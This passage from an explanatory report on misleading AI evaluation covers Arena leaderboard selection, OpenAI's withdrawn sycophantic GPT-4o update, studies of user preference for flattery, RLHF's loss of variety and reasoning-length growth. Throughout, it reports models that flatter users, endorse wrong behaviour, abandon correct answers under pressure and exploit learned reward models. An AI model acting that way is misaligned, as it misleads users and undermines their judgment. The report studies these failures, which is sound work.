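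The simulated 50-point gain is much harder to get by luck. It implies the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times the error after 3,000 votes. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like each version. The two sides were therefore partly estimating different things. Arena's 11 points are the effect of choosing the luckiest of many equal models, while the 50 points also include the effect of choosing the one voters like best.

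Arena says that second effect is harmless because any substantial gain must come from a better model, and a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. This is right only if voters prefer better answers. If a company tests 27 versions with different tones, the winner may simply be the one whose tone visitors enjoy most. This is then best-of-n sampling, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, except that the company chooses among whole models and voters replace the reward model.

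Luck cannot have been the main reason for the experimental Maverick's rank. Arena required at least 2,000 votes before it listed a privately tested model. With 2,000 votes each, the luckiest of 27 identical models would gain about 16 points by chance, which was worth around four places in the part of the ranking where Cohere ran its test. The gap between second and 32nd place is far larger. The advantage would also shrink to less than two points if the model then received 18,000 more votes, because the early votes would make up only a tenth of the total.

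Collecting new votes does not remove an artifact of preference training. If a model has been trained to flatter users and voters enjoy the flattery, the next 18,000 voters will probably enjoy it too. The same is true if a company selected a version for its tone without training it further. Only a test that does not depend on voters' tastes, such as questions with known answers, can show whether the preferred version is also more accurate.

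*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes one experiment of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. They then compared the models' answers to 500 Arena questions with those of Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o as the judge, and tested the models' knowledge with MMLU.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
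|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an LLM judge, so it cannot show how much a model would gain with real voters. The models may also have become better at the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make, which MMLU does not test. Still, the win rate alone would have looked like a general improvement. The researchers used ordinary supervised training, so such a gain does not require a reward model.

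The researchers asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. This rule addresses lucky scores, but it would not have corrected the impression that Meta's announcement gave, because voters might well have continued to prefer the experimental version, and the downloadable Maverick would still have been a different model. The data company Surge AI later criticized voters' judgment across the whole leaderboard.

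## The flattering GPT-4o update that passed its tests, April 2025

Less than three weeks after Meta released Llama 4, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tested the update before the launch on a small group of users, who liked it.

OpenAI first published a short account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on May 2, 2025, and described the training and the release checks in more detail.

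### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* for April 25 listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

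Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) put this claim in its headline, although the article noted that OpenAI was not sharing benchmarks because the improvements were hard to quantify. On April 26, the original version of The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also quoted Altman admitting that the model "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery. By Monday, the technology site BGR had asked which objective tests could support the claim and reported that users had posted many examples on social media over the weekend.

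OpenAI had described an earlier update more carefully. In August 2024, it wrote in its release notes that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer" a new version of GPT-4o and that this was not a new frontier-class model. User tests can support a claim about what users prefer, but not one about a model's intelligence.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the new model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

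### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

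Changes that look harmless one at a time can have a large effect together. In an invented example, the starting model gives a balanced answer and a flattering one equally often, the combined reward is 0.4 higher for the balanced answer, and β is 0.2. By the reweighting rule, the trained model flatters the user 12% of the time. A change that narrows the reward gap to 0.3 raises this share to 18%, an increase that a small test could easily miss. Three such changes narrow the gap to 0.1 and raise the share to 38%, even though the combined reward still favors the balanced answer.

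Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict clicks and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. A click rates a single answer, so such a model could not learn by comparing pairs of answers, as reward models usually do. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, who coauthored the over-optimization experiments with gold and proxy reward models. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and judges the answer. This is always true of clicks in ChatGPT, unlike the crowdworkers' judgments that Sharma and colleagues collected.

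OpenAI could establish some of the facts directly, such as the dates, the new reward, the test results and the reasons for the launch decision. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. It called its view of the combined changes' role an "early assessment", and said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports an experiment that could separate the causes, such as retraining the same model without the click reward.

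The accounts also leave unclear how new the use of clicks was. The first describes them as a normal part of teaching models to follow OpenAI's principles, while the second lists the click reward among the things the update introduced. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the clicks this way before, despite collecting them for years.

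### How the update passed its release checks

OpenAI tests new models offline on fixed sets of requests covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results generally looked good, including those on behavior. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, which is explicitly discouraged in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as models that mirror their users or encourage emotional reliance, but the company had not made this work part of the release process.

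Experts inside the company also talked with the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had not told the testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The testers' warnings came closest to identifying the fault, but OpenAI had no measurement from them to compare with the good scores.

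The safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to cause direct harm, but they also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI does not report separate safety results for this update, but the update presumably passed, because OpenAI runs these checks before it tests a model on users. These tests could easily miss a model that harms well-meaning users by agreeing with them. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

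Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one. It compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. However, OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so the test partly measured the same thing as the reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, both the training and the A/B test will favor a flattering model.

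OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert argues that engineers are trained to trust measurements over gut feelings, and that with so many measurements it is easy to believe they cover everything important. He also rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose to keep people chatting, because people who train model behavior at several laboratories told him they were not thinking about retention. Outsiders cannot check that claim.

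The improvement in personality that Altman announced was a false gain. The improvement in intelligence may have been real, since the math and coding tests apparently showed no problem, but OpenAI published no results that would show whether it was. Lambert asks whether the withdrawn model might have been a better assistant for most tasks and a bad one only for personal reflection and debate.

### What OpenAI promised to change

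In its second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. If necessary, it would block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers, better offline and A/B tests, and release notes explaining the known limitations of even small updates.

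The company has only partly kept this last promise. In June 2025, its notes on an update to ChatGPT's voice mode listed known faults, including occasional drops in audio quality. But its notes on the February, March and May 2026 updates to ChatGPT's fast models describe better style, tone and accuracy without naming any weaknesses in the models' behavior.

OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using clicks as a reward. In the first, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help only if users become less satisfied with a sycophantic model over time, and a three-week experiment in 2026 did not show that they do.

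### Why people rate agreement highly

Controlled experiments since the rollback have compared sycophantic models with less sycophantic ones. They confirm that users like agreement, and several also measure the effect on users' judgment or on the accuracy of the answers.

#### Advice about conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average. In one example from the study, described by The Decoder, someone had hung trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

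Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people talked with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic models more, and were about 13% more willing to use them again. After the live chats, those who had used a sycophantic model were 25% more convinced than the critical group that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. A developer watching ratings and return visits would see the apparent improvement but not these effects.

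Warmth does not seem to explain the effect on judgment. One experiment presented both kinds of reply in either a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they compared endorsement only with criticism, and that participants may simply have disliked a model that told them they had behaved badly. The study had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

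#### Three weeks of personal advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both models had the same instructions on tone and formatting. In a study of 391 people who discussed a personal situation, those who used the sycophantic model reported much more validation and emotional support, but not significantly better practical advice.

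In another study, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, in random order and without labels. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, compared with the one third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice. People chose for different reasons, depending on what they wanted from the conversation, and a single preference vote would not record those reasons.

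The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them talked to an assigned model every other day, and a control group used none. Users of the sycophantic model consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood. A satisfaction survey would therefore have favored the sycophantic model at the end of the three weeks as well as on the first day. But its users were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This is only modest evidence of harm, because the difference is small and they did not spend less time with other people.

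Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues compared single conversations with the sycophantic and neutral models among 1,099 people. The sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the criticism in their comparison group, which could have made people more willing to apologize. The two teams studied different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

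#### Ratings and accuracy

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared user ratings with scores on tests that have known answers. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Three were instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no added instruction. They tested each version on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, and on TruthfulQA with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how far each version's ratings exceeded those of the accuracy-first version, after statistical adjustment.

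| Version | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| No added instruction | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that was most accurate under pressure got the lowest ratings. The ratings also showed no clear difference between the ordinary model and the strongly sycophantic one, which ended up wrong on more than nine out of ten questions. With only about 50 people per version, a small difference in ratings could have gone unnoticed. Even so, an A/B test based on satisfaction would give little warning of such a large loss of accuracy.

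The MMLU-Pro column suggests why OpenAI's offline tests could look good in April 2025. All four versions scored about the same on these questions, in which the user states no opinion for the model to agree with.

These figures do not prove that people prefer wrong answers. Participants gave their ratings in policy discussions, where no answer was simply correct, while accuracy was measured in separate tests without people. Naveed and Fain also cannot tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. The study therefore detected no harm from sycophancy, though the emails may have been too easy to reveal any.

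### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but some users valued the warmer model and protested. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes* (LatestLY, 2025) reported that on August 13 Altman announced GPT-4o would return for all paying users and that OpenAI was working on GPT-5's personality. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026. According to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026), the model still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model and had been at the center of lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

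The protesters were not asking for the April 25 version, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides sycophancy, so people may have missed GPT-4o's tone, humor or simply its familiarity. The protests do not show how many users missed GPT-4o, since the people most attached to a product are the most likely to complain.

Still, the benefits some of them described deserve to be taken seriously. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' posts about ChatGPT. One described a woman for whom validation had brought "real positive outcomes" in her mental health and life, and a mental health professional defended the model's affirming approach. Other users wrote that ChatGPT's praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position. The three-week experiment gives some support to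 both sides, since people felt better after talking to the sycophantic model but did not become more open to being wrong or feel better understood by other people.

Arena's voters also preferred very positive answers to neutral ones. A warm reply can be a real improvement for someone who wants comfort, and in that case high ratings are fair evidence of improvement.

A developer might be able to keep a model's friendly style while removing its tendency to agree with users, since a friendly style did not by itself affect people's judgment in the conflict experiment. But this may be difficult in practice, because people rated Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version the least respectful of the four even though it had instructions to remain respectful.

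### Sycophancy tests in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a sycophancy test on conversations resembling real use. Lower scores are better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This time OpenAI had checked a random sample of answers for sycophancy, so the A/B tests could detect it even when users approved of the answers.

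However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the published results, they may overstate the improvement, for the same reason that a reward model's score does. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, argues that such training may eventually teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, but accepts that subtler flattery would still be a large improvement in the short term.

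Later OpenAI reports give sycophancy less prominence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on it. It does include a test of whether models encourage emotional reliance. In simulated conversations designed to provoke this, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% for the previous default model. This test doesn't measure sycophancy, because a model can discourage reliance and still agree with a false claim. The safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, doesn't mention sycophancy.

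In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also highlighted the opposite fault, which it calls "wet blanket" responses. It makes sense to track both because a model could score well on a sycophancy test by discouraging everyone. Anthropic's April 2026 system card includes an automated audit of model behavior and external comparisons made with Petri, a tool for such audits.

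The companies' own results thus suggest that sycophancy declined from one model to the next, but they come from different tests and cannot be compared across companies. Public benchmarks show that sycophancy remains. Without any added instruction, GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user's stated view on 71.7% of the questions in a survey about language research, whereas a neutral model would do so about half the time. When a user said they really liked a text, the model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties.

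How sycophantic a model appears also depends on the test. Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic version wrongly changed its answer only 15.4% of the time when a user questioned it. The same version got 8.7% of the TruthfulQA questions right after a user had argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. A company that reported only the first test could make this version look fairly reliable.

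## Uniform style and loss of variety, 2023 to 2026

A careful reader can spot flattery or padding in a single answer, but can detect uniformity only by comparing many answers and seeing that a model gives the same idea every time or writes about every subject in the same style. Reward models score answers one at a time, and voters and LLM judges usually compare one answer from each of two models. A model can therefore lose most of its variety while its ratings from all three go up.

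### How less variety can raise an average score

Suppose a user wants a slogan for a bakery. One model has ten slogans that it gives equally often, with quality scores of 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 out of 10. A second model always gives the slogan that scores 7. A judge compares one slogan from each model, picks the better one and splits ties evenly.

| | Varied model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|
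| Mean quality | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Win rate against the other | 25% | 75% |
| Different slogans in ten tries, on average | 6.5 | 1 |
| Best slogan in ten tries, on average | 8.5 | 7.0 |

The uniform model has a higher mean score and win rate, and it is the better choice for a user who wants a single slogan. But a user who asks ten times gets nothing new after the first try, and every other bakery that uses the model gets the same slogan.

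RLHF pushes models in this direction because it shifts probability toward the highest-scoring answers, and only the KL penalty limits the shift.

Human raters can add to the effect by preferring familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to favor answers that were already more likely under the base model, even among equally correct answers, and collecting more comparisons does not remove this preference. If the reward for equally good answers includes a bonus of α · log π₀(y), the reweighting rule makes each answer's new probability proportional to

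π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3. Three equally good answers that began with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 78%, 17% and 5%.

### What RLHF gains and loses

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both the performance of language models and the variety of their answers. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project, and compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling. For general instructions, they used the existing AlpacaFarm models. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers with reference answers on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of requests, such as news articles for the models trained on Reddit posts.

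RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning in both settings. Its performance dropped much less on the hardest test, which used multi-step instructions, but both methods' performance dropped by about the same amount on news articles. Length bias may explain part of the gain on instructions, because AlpacaFarm's RLHF model wrote much longer answers than its starting model.

To measure variety, the team drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and calculated three scores:

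- The number of distinct words and short phrases, corrected for length.
- One minus the average similarity of the summaries' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
- The balance of contradictions and implications between sentences from different summaries, as classified by another language model.

RLHF scored much lower than supervised fine-tuning on the first two measures, and the third showed no meaningful difference. The team then pooled one summary from each post to see whether the models wrote similarly about different subjects, and found that RLHF reduced variety only slightly. Best-of-16 sampling, which used the same kind of reward model, did not reduce it on the first two measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain the loss.

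A stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and the variety of summaries for a given post, although under the reweighting rule it should preserve variety. Actual training may therefore end up far from the rule's exact solution.

These results come from short summaries, where a reader usually needs only one good version. In initial tests on the instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts. They suggest that RLHF is a good choice for chatbots, while supervised fine-tuning may be better for writing stories or generating many different attacks to test a model's safety.

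#### Other causes of uniformity

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. After preference optimization, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. But those questions have factual answers, so a model that answers correctly should give the same answer each time. The paper also cites evidence that templates, the fixed formats developers put around a conversation, reduce variety.

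*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety.

The loss of variety is also avoidable in RLHF. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a modified version of RLHF that produced more varied answers, and GPT-4 graded them higher than answers from ordinary RLHF for all three models compared.

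### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between models often doesn't give users more variety, because different models give similar answers. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. In the main analysis, which covered 25 models, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

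Some answers overlapped word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

#### How much similarity is normal

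Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of 0.8 with that of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject, vocabulary and format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. The excess similarity is therefore real, but much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

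The two teams also disagree about the paper's best-known example, "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues originally reported that the models' answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had shared. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. A river also appeared in 81% of 750 answers from newer models.

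These figures show even more concentration on a single idea than "two clusters" implied, so that was a poor description. However, time was not a typical topic, as it was among the least varied of the twelve. Jiang and colleagues have since revised the paper to refer to two "visually prominent regions" in a chart and to acknowledge that unrelated answers are "not a matched baseline".

A different prompt can recover some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery", the answers' embeddings spread out much more. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, more answers were unclassifiable, and the team did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

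#### Reward models and equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested how reward models score different answers of similar quality. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people compared the answers in each of ten pairs. The team compared these 31,250 judgments with scores from six reward models, LLM judges and ordinary language models. The scores matched human ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

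Part of this drop arises because the answers differ less in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all answers, but 0.29 among answers whose quality varies only 30% as much, even though the reward model's errors are just as large. The result therefore does not prove that reward models are especially bad at judging unusual answers.

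Even random errors in a reward model can make the trained model uniform. Suppose two equally good answers start out equally likely, and the reward model happens to score one 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, the trained model will give that answer 98% of the time. Jiang and colleagues did not train models to test this, and they leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining data, preference training or models learning from one another's output.

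### A stylistic habit and its possible cause

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) measures antithesis, the habit of defining something by what it is not. It counts phrases such as "rather than" in 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words, while the similar phrase "instead of" became less common.

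The team also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Given 200 abstracts from 2019, GPT-4o used the phrase about as rarely as the original papers, but GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals.

Two of the researchers then judged uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from. In the main set, one found 12% of the uses from 2026 annoying and the other found 8%, while neither found more than 2% of those from 2019 annoying. The median paper from 2026 had six uses. At the 12% rate, a reader has about an even chance of finding at least one of the six annoying, but a judge who sees only one sentence will usually have no objection.

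The two readers marked 91 and 66 uses in this set as annoying, but agreed on only 19. They had also expected the newer uses to annoy them more, so these rates are a rough guide to how other readers would react.

#### What the preference data show

Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public sets of answer comparisons, correcting for length. In the two sets with human raters, an answer containing "rather than" had a 58% (HelpSteer2) or 55% (HelpSteer3) chance of winning an otherwise even comparison. The chance was 52% in a set from the Tülu 3 project, where GPT-4o was the judge. The phrase made no difference in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was the judge.

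These answers differed in other ways too, so the team tested four reward models on nearly identical sentences. All four scored sentences with a "rather than" clause higher than versions without it. Much of this was a preference for longer text, but the original also scored higher than a version with a different clause of the same length in about 70% of cases. For sentences from 2019, only two of the four models clearly favored the original over the same-length version. The replacement clauses also differed in content, so the test cannot completely isolate the effect of the phrase.

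Prompt wording can also encourage the habit. UltraFeedback randomly instructed models to focus on honesty, helpfulness or another principle. Models told to be honest had 15% higher odds of using "rather than" than those told to be helpful. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this is good evidence of their effect, but it doesn't show what training for honesty would do.

#### The missing step

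The most direct test of preference training used versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, saved after each stage of training. The final stage was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table shows uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in papers written from the same abstracts.

| Author | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original human-signed papers | 0.07 | 1.11 |
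| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3, final version | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

DPO did not lead to frequent use of the phrase, even though the project's preference data slightly favored it. Tülu 3's papers were short and contained few uses of the phrase, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the cause lies in the data and goals of commercial preference training, which they could not examine.

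The evidence supports only part of that explanation. Human raters slightly favor the phrase, and some reward models have learned to score it higher, as they have with lists and bold text. But nobody has yet shown that preference optimization creates the habit in a model.

### Whether anyone reported uniformity as an improvement

Kirk and colleagues reported the loss of variety as a drawback, and Jiang and colleagues described it as a long-term risk. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a web commentary, calls it a "severe loss" that cripples creative writing and can make models refuse to write unrhymed poems.

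A false gain is more likely to arise indirectly, when a company announces better writing based on scores for single answers. OpenAI, for example, announced better style and tone in its notes on its 2026 ChatGPT updates. Such a claim may be true of a typical answer even if the answers have become more alike. There is little evidence that companies have presented uniformity as better writing, consistency or reliability, because Kirk, Jiang, Zamaraeva and their colleagues did not compare companies' announcements with blind tests of the same models.

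Other tests show how such a mistake could happen. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI help can raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar. In the antithesis project, two other readers could not reliably tell passages by GPT models from those published in 2019, although they took "rather than" as a sign of AI writing. Readers in a blind test can therefore fail to recognize AI writing in single passages even when a habit is obvious across hundreds of papers.

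LLM judges may be even less suitable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a study in which a model grading creative writing preferred typical AI style to less predictable human writing. The paper itself reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which writing it prefers as a judge. A judge's preference for predictable prose may therefore have causes other than post-training.

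### When users want the same answer

Variety is a fault when a request has only one valid answer, as did about a quarter of the real requests that Jiang and colleagues classified as open- or closed-ended. A customer who asks twice about a refund policy should get the same reply. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which showed only that it was guessing. In such cases, a developer can fairly report greater consistency as an improvement if the repeated answer is correct.

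Making a model more random is also a poor remedy for uniformity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research in which raising the *temperature* setting, which makes unlikely words more probable, increased incoherence more than novelty.

A better test is to draw several answers to an open-ended request, remove the bad ones and count the different ideas that remain. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each idea, the *effective number of ideas* is

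exp(−Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ)

The effective number of ideas is 10 when ten ideas are equally common and 1 when every answer repeats the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 1.86 among the newer models' answers that offered only one metaphor for time, and 85% of those answers used a river.

Judging whether this variety is too low requires knowing how varied people's answers are. People also compare time to a river, which is one of their oldest metaphors for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three requests, but did not use the answers as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

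## Growing length in reasoning and rubric-trained models, 2025 to 2026

Reasoning models learn mainly from answers that a program can check, such as the result of a math problem, and some newer chat models learn from lists of written criteria. Neither reward is a learned model of human preference, so these models are a test of whether the mistakes people made about RLHF recur with another kind of reward. Answers grew longer, as they had in early RLHF, and many researchers took the added length as a sign of better reasoning.

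### DeepSeek-R1 and "thinking time"

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model trained from a base model with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules rewarded answers for a correct final result and for following the required format. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because it had found that models exploit learned reward models in long training runs.

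During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. DeepSeek wrote that the model "naturally learns to solve reasoning tasks with more thinking time". It also described an "aha moment", when R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while reconsidering its steps. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated this account and added that such reflection arises "spontaneously".

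The gain in accuracy is well supported because AIME questions have known answers. The "aha moment" is weaker evidence. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 math questions to R1-Zero's base model, and some of its answers already included "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but on nearly half of the questions, its answers with reflection were no more accurate than its answers without it.

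### How GRPO favors long wrong answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Right answers have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative one. Apart from two terms that limit how far the model may change, GRPO then maximizes

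average over answers of (1/length) · Σ (p_new/p_old) · A

The sum runs over the answer's tokens, and p_new/p_old is a token's probability after the update divided by its probability before it. Liu and colleagues argue that the factor 1/length causes part of the growth in length.

Suppose a model writes four answers, two right with a reward of 1 and two wrong with a reward of 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, the weights per token are

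−1/100 = −0.01 and −1/1,000 = −0.001

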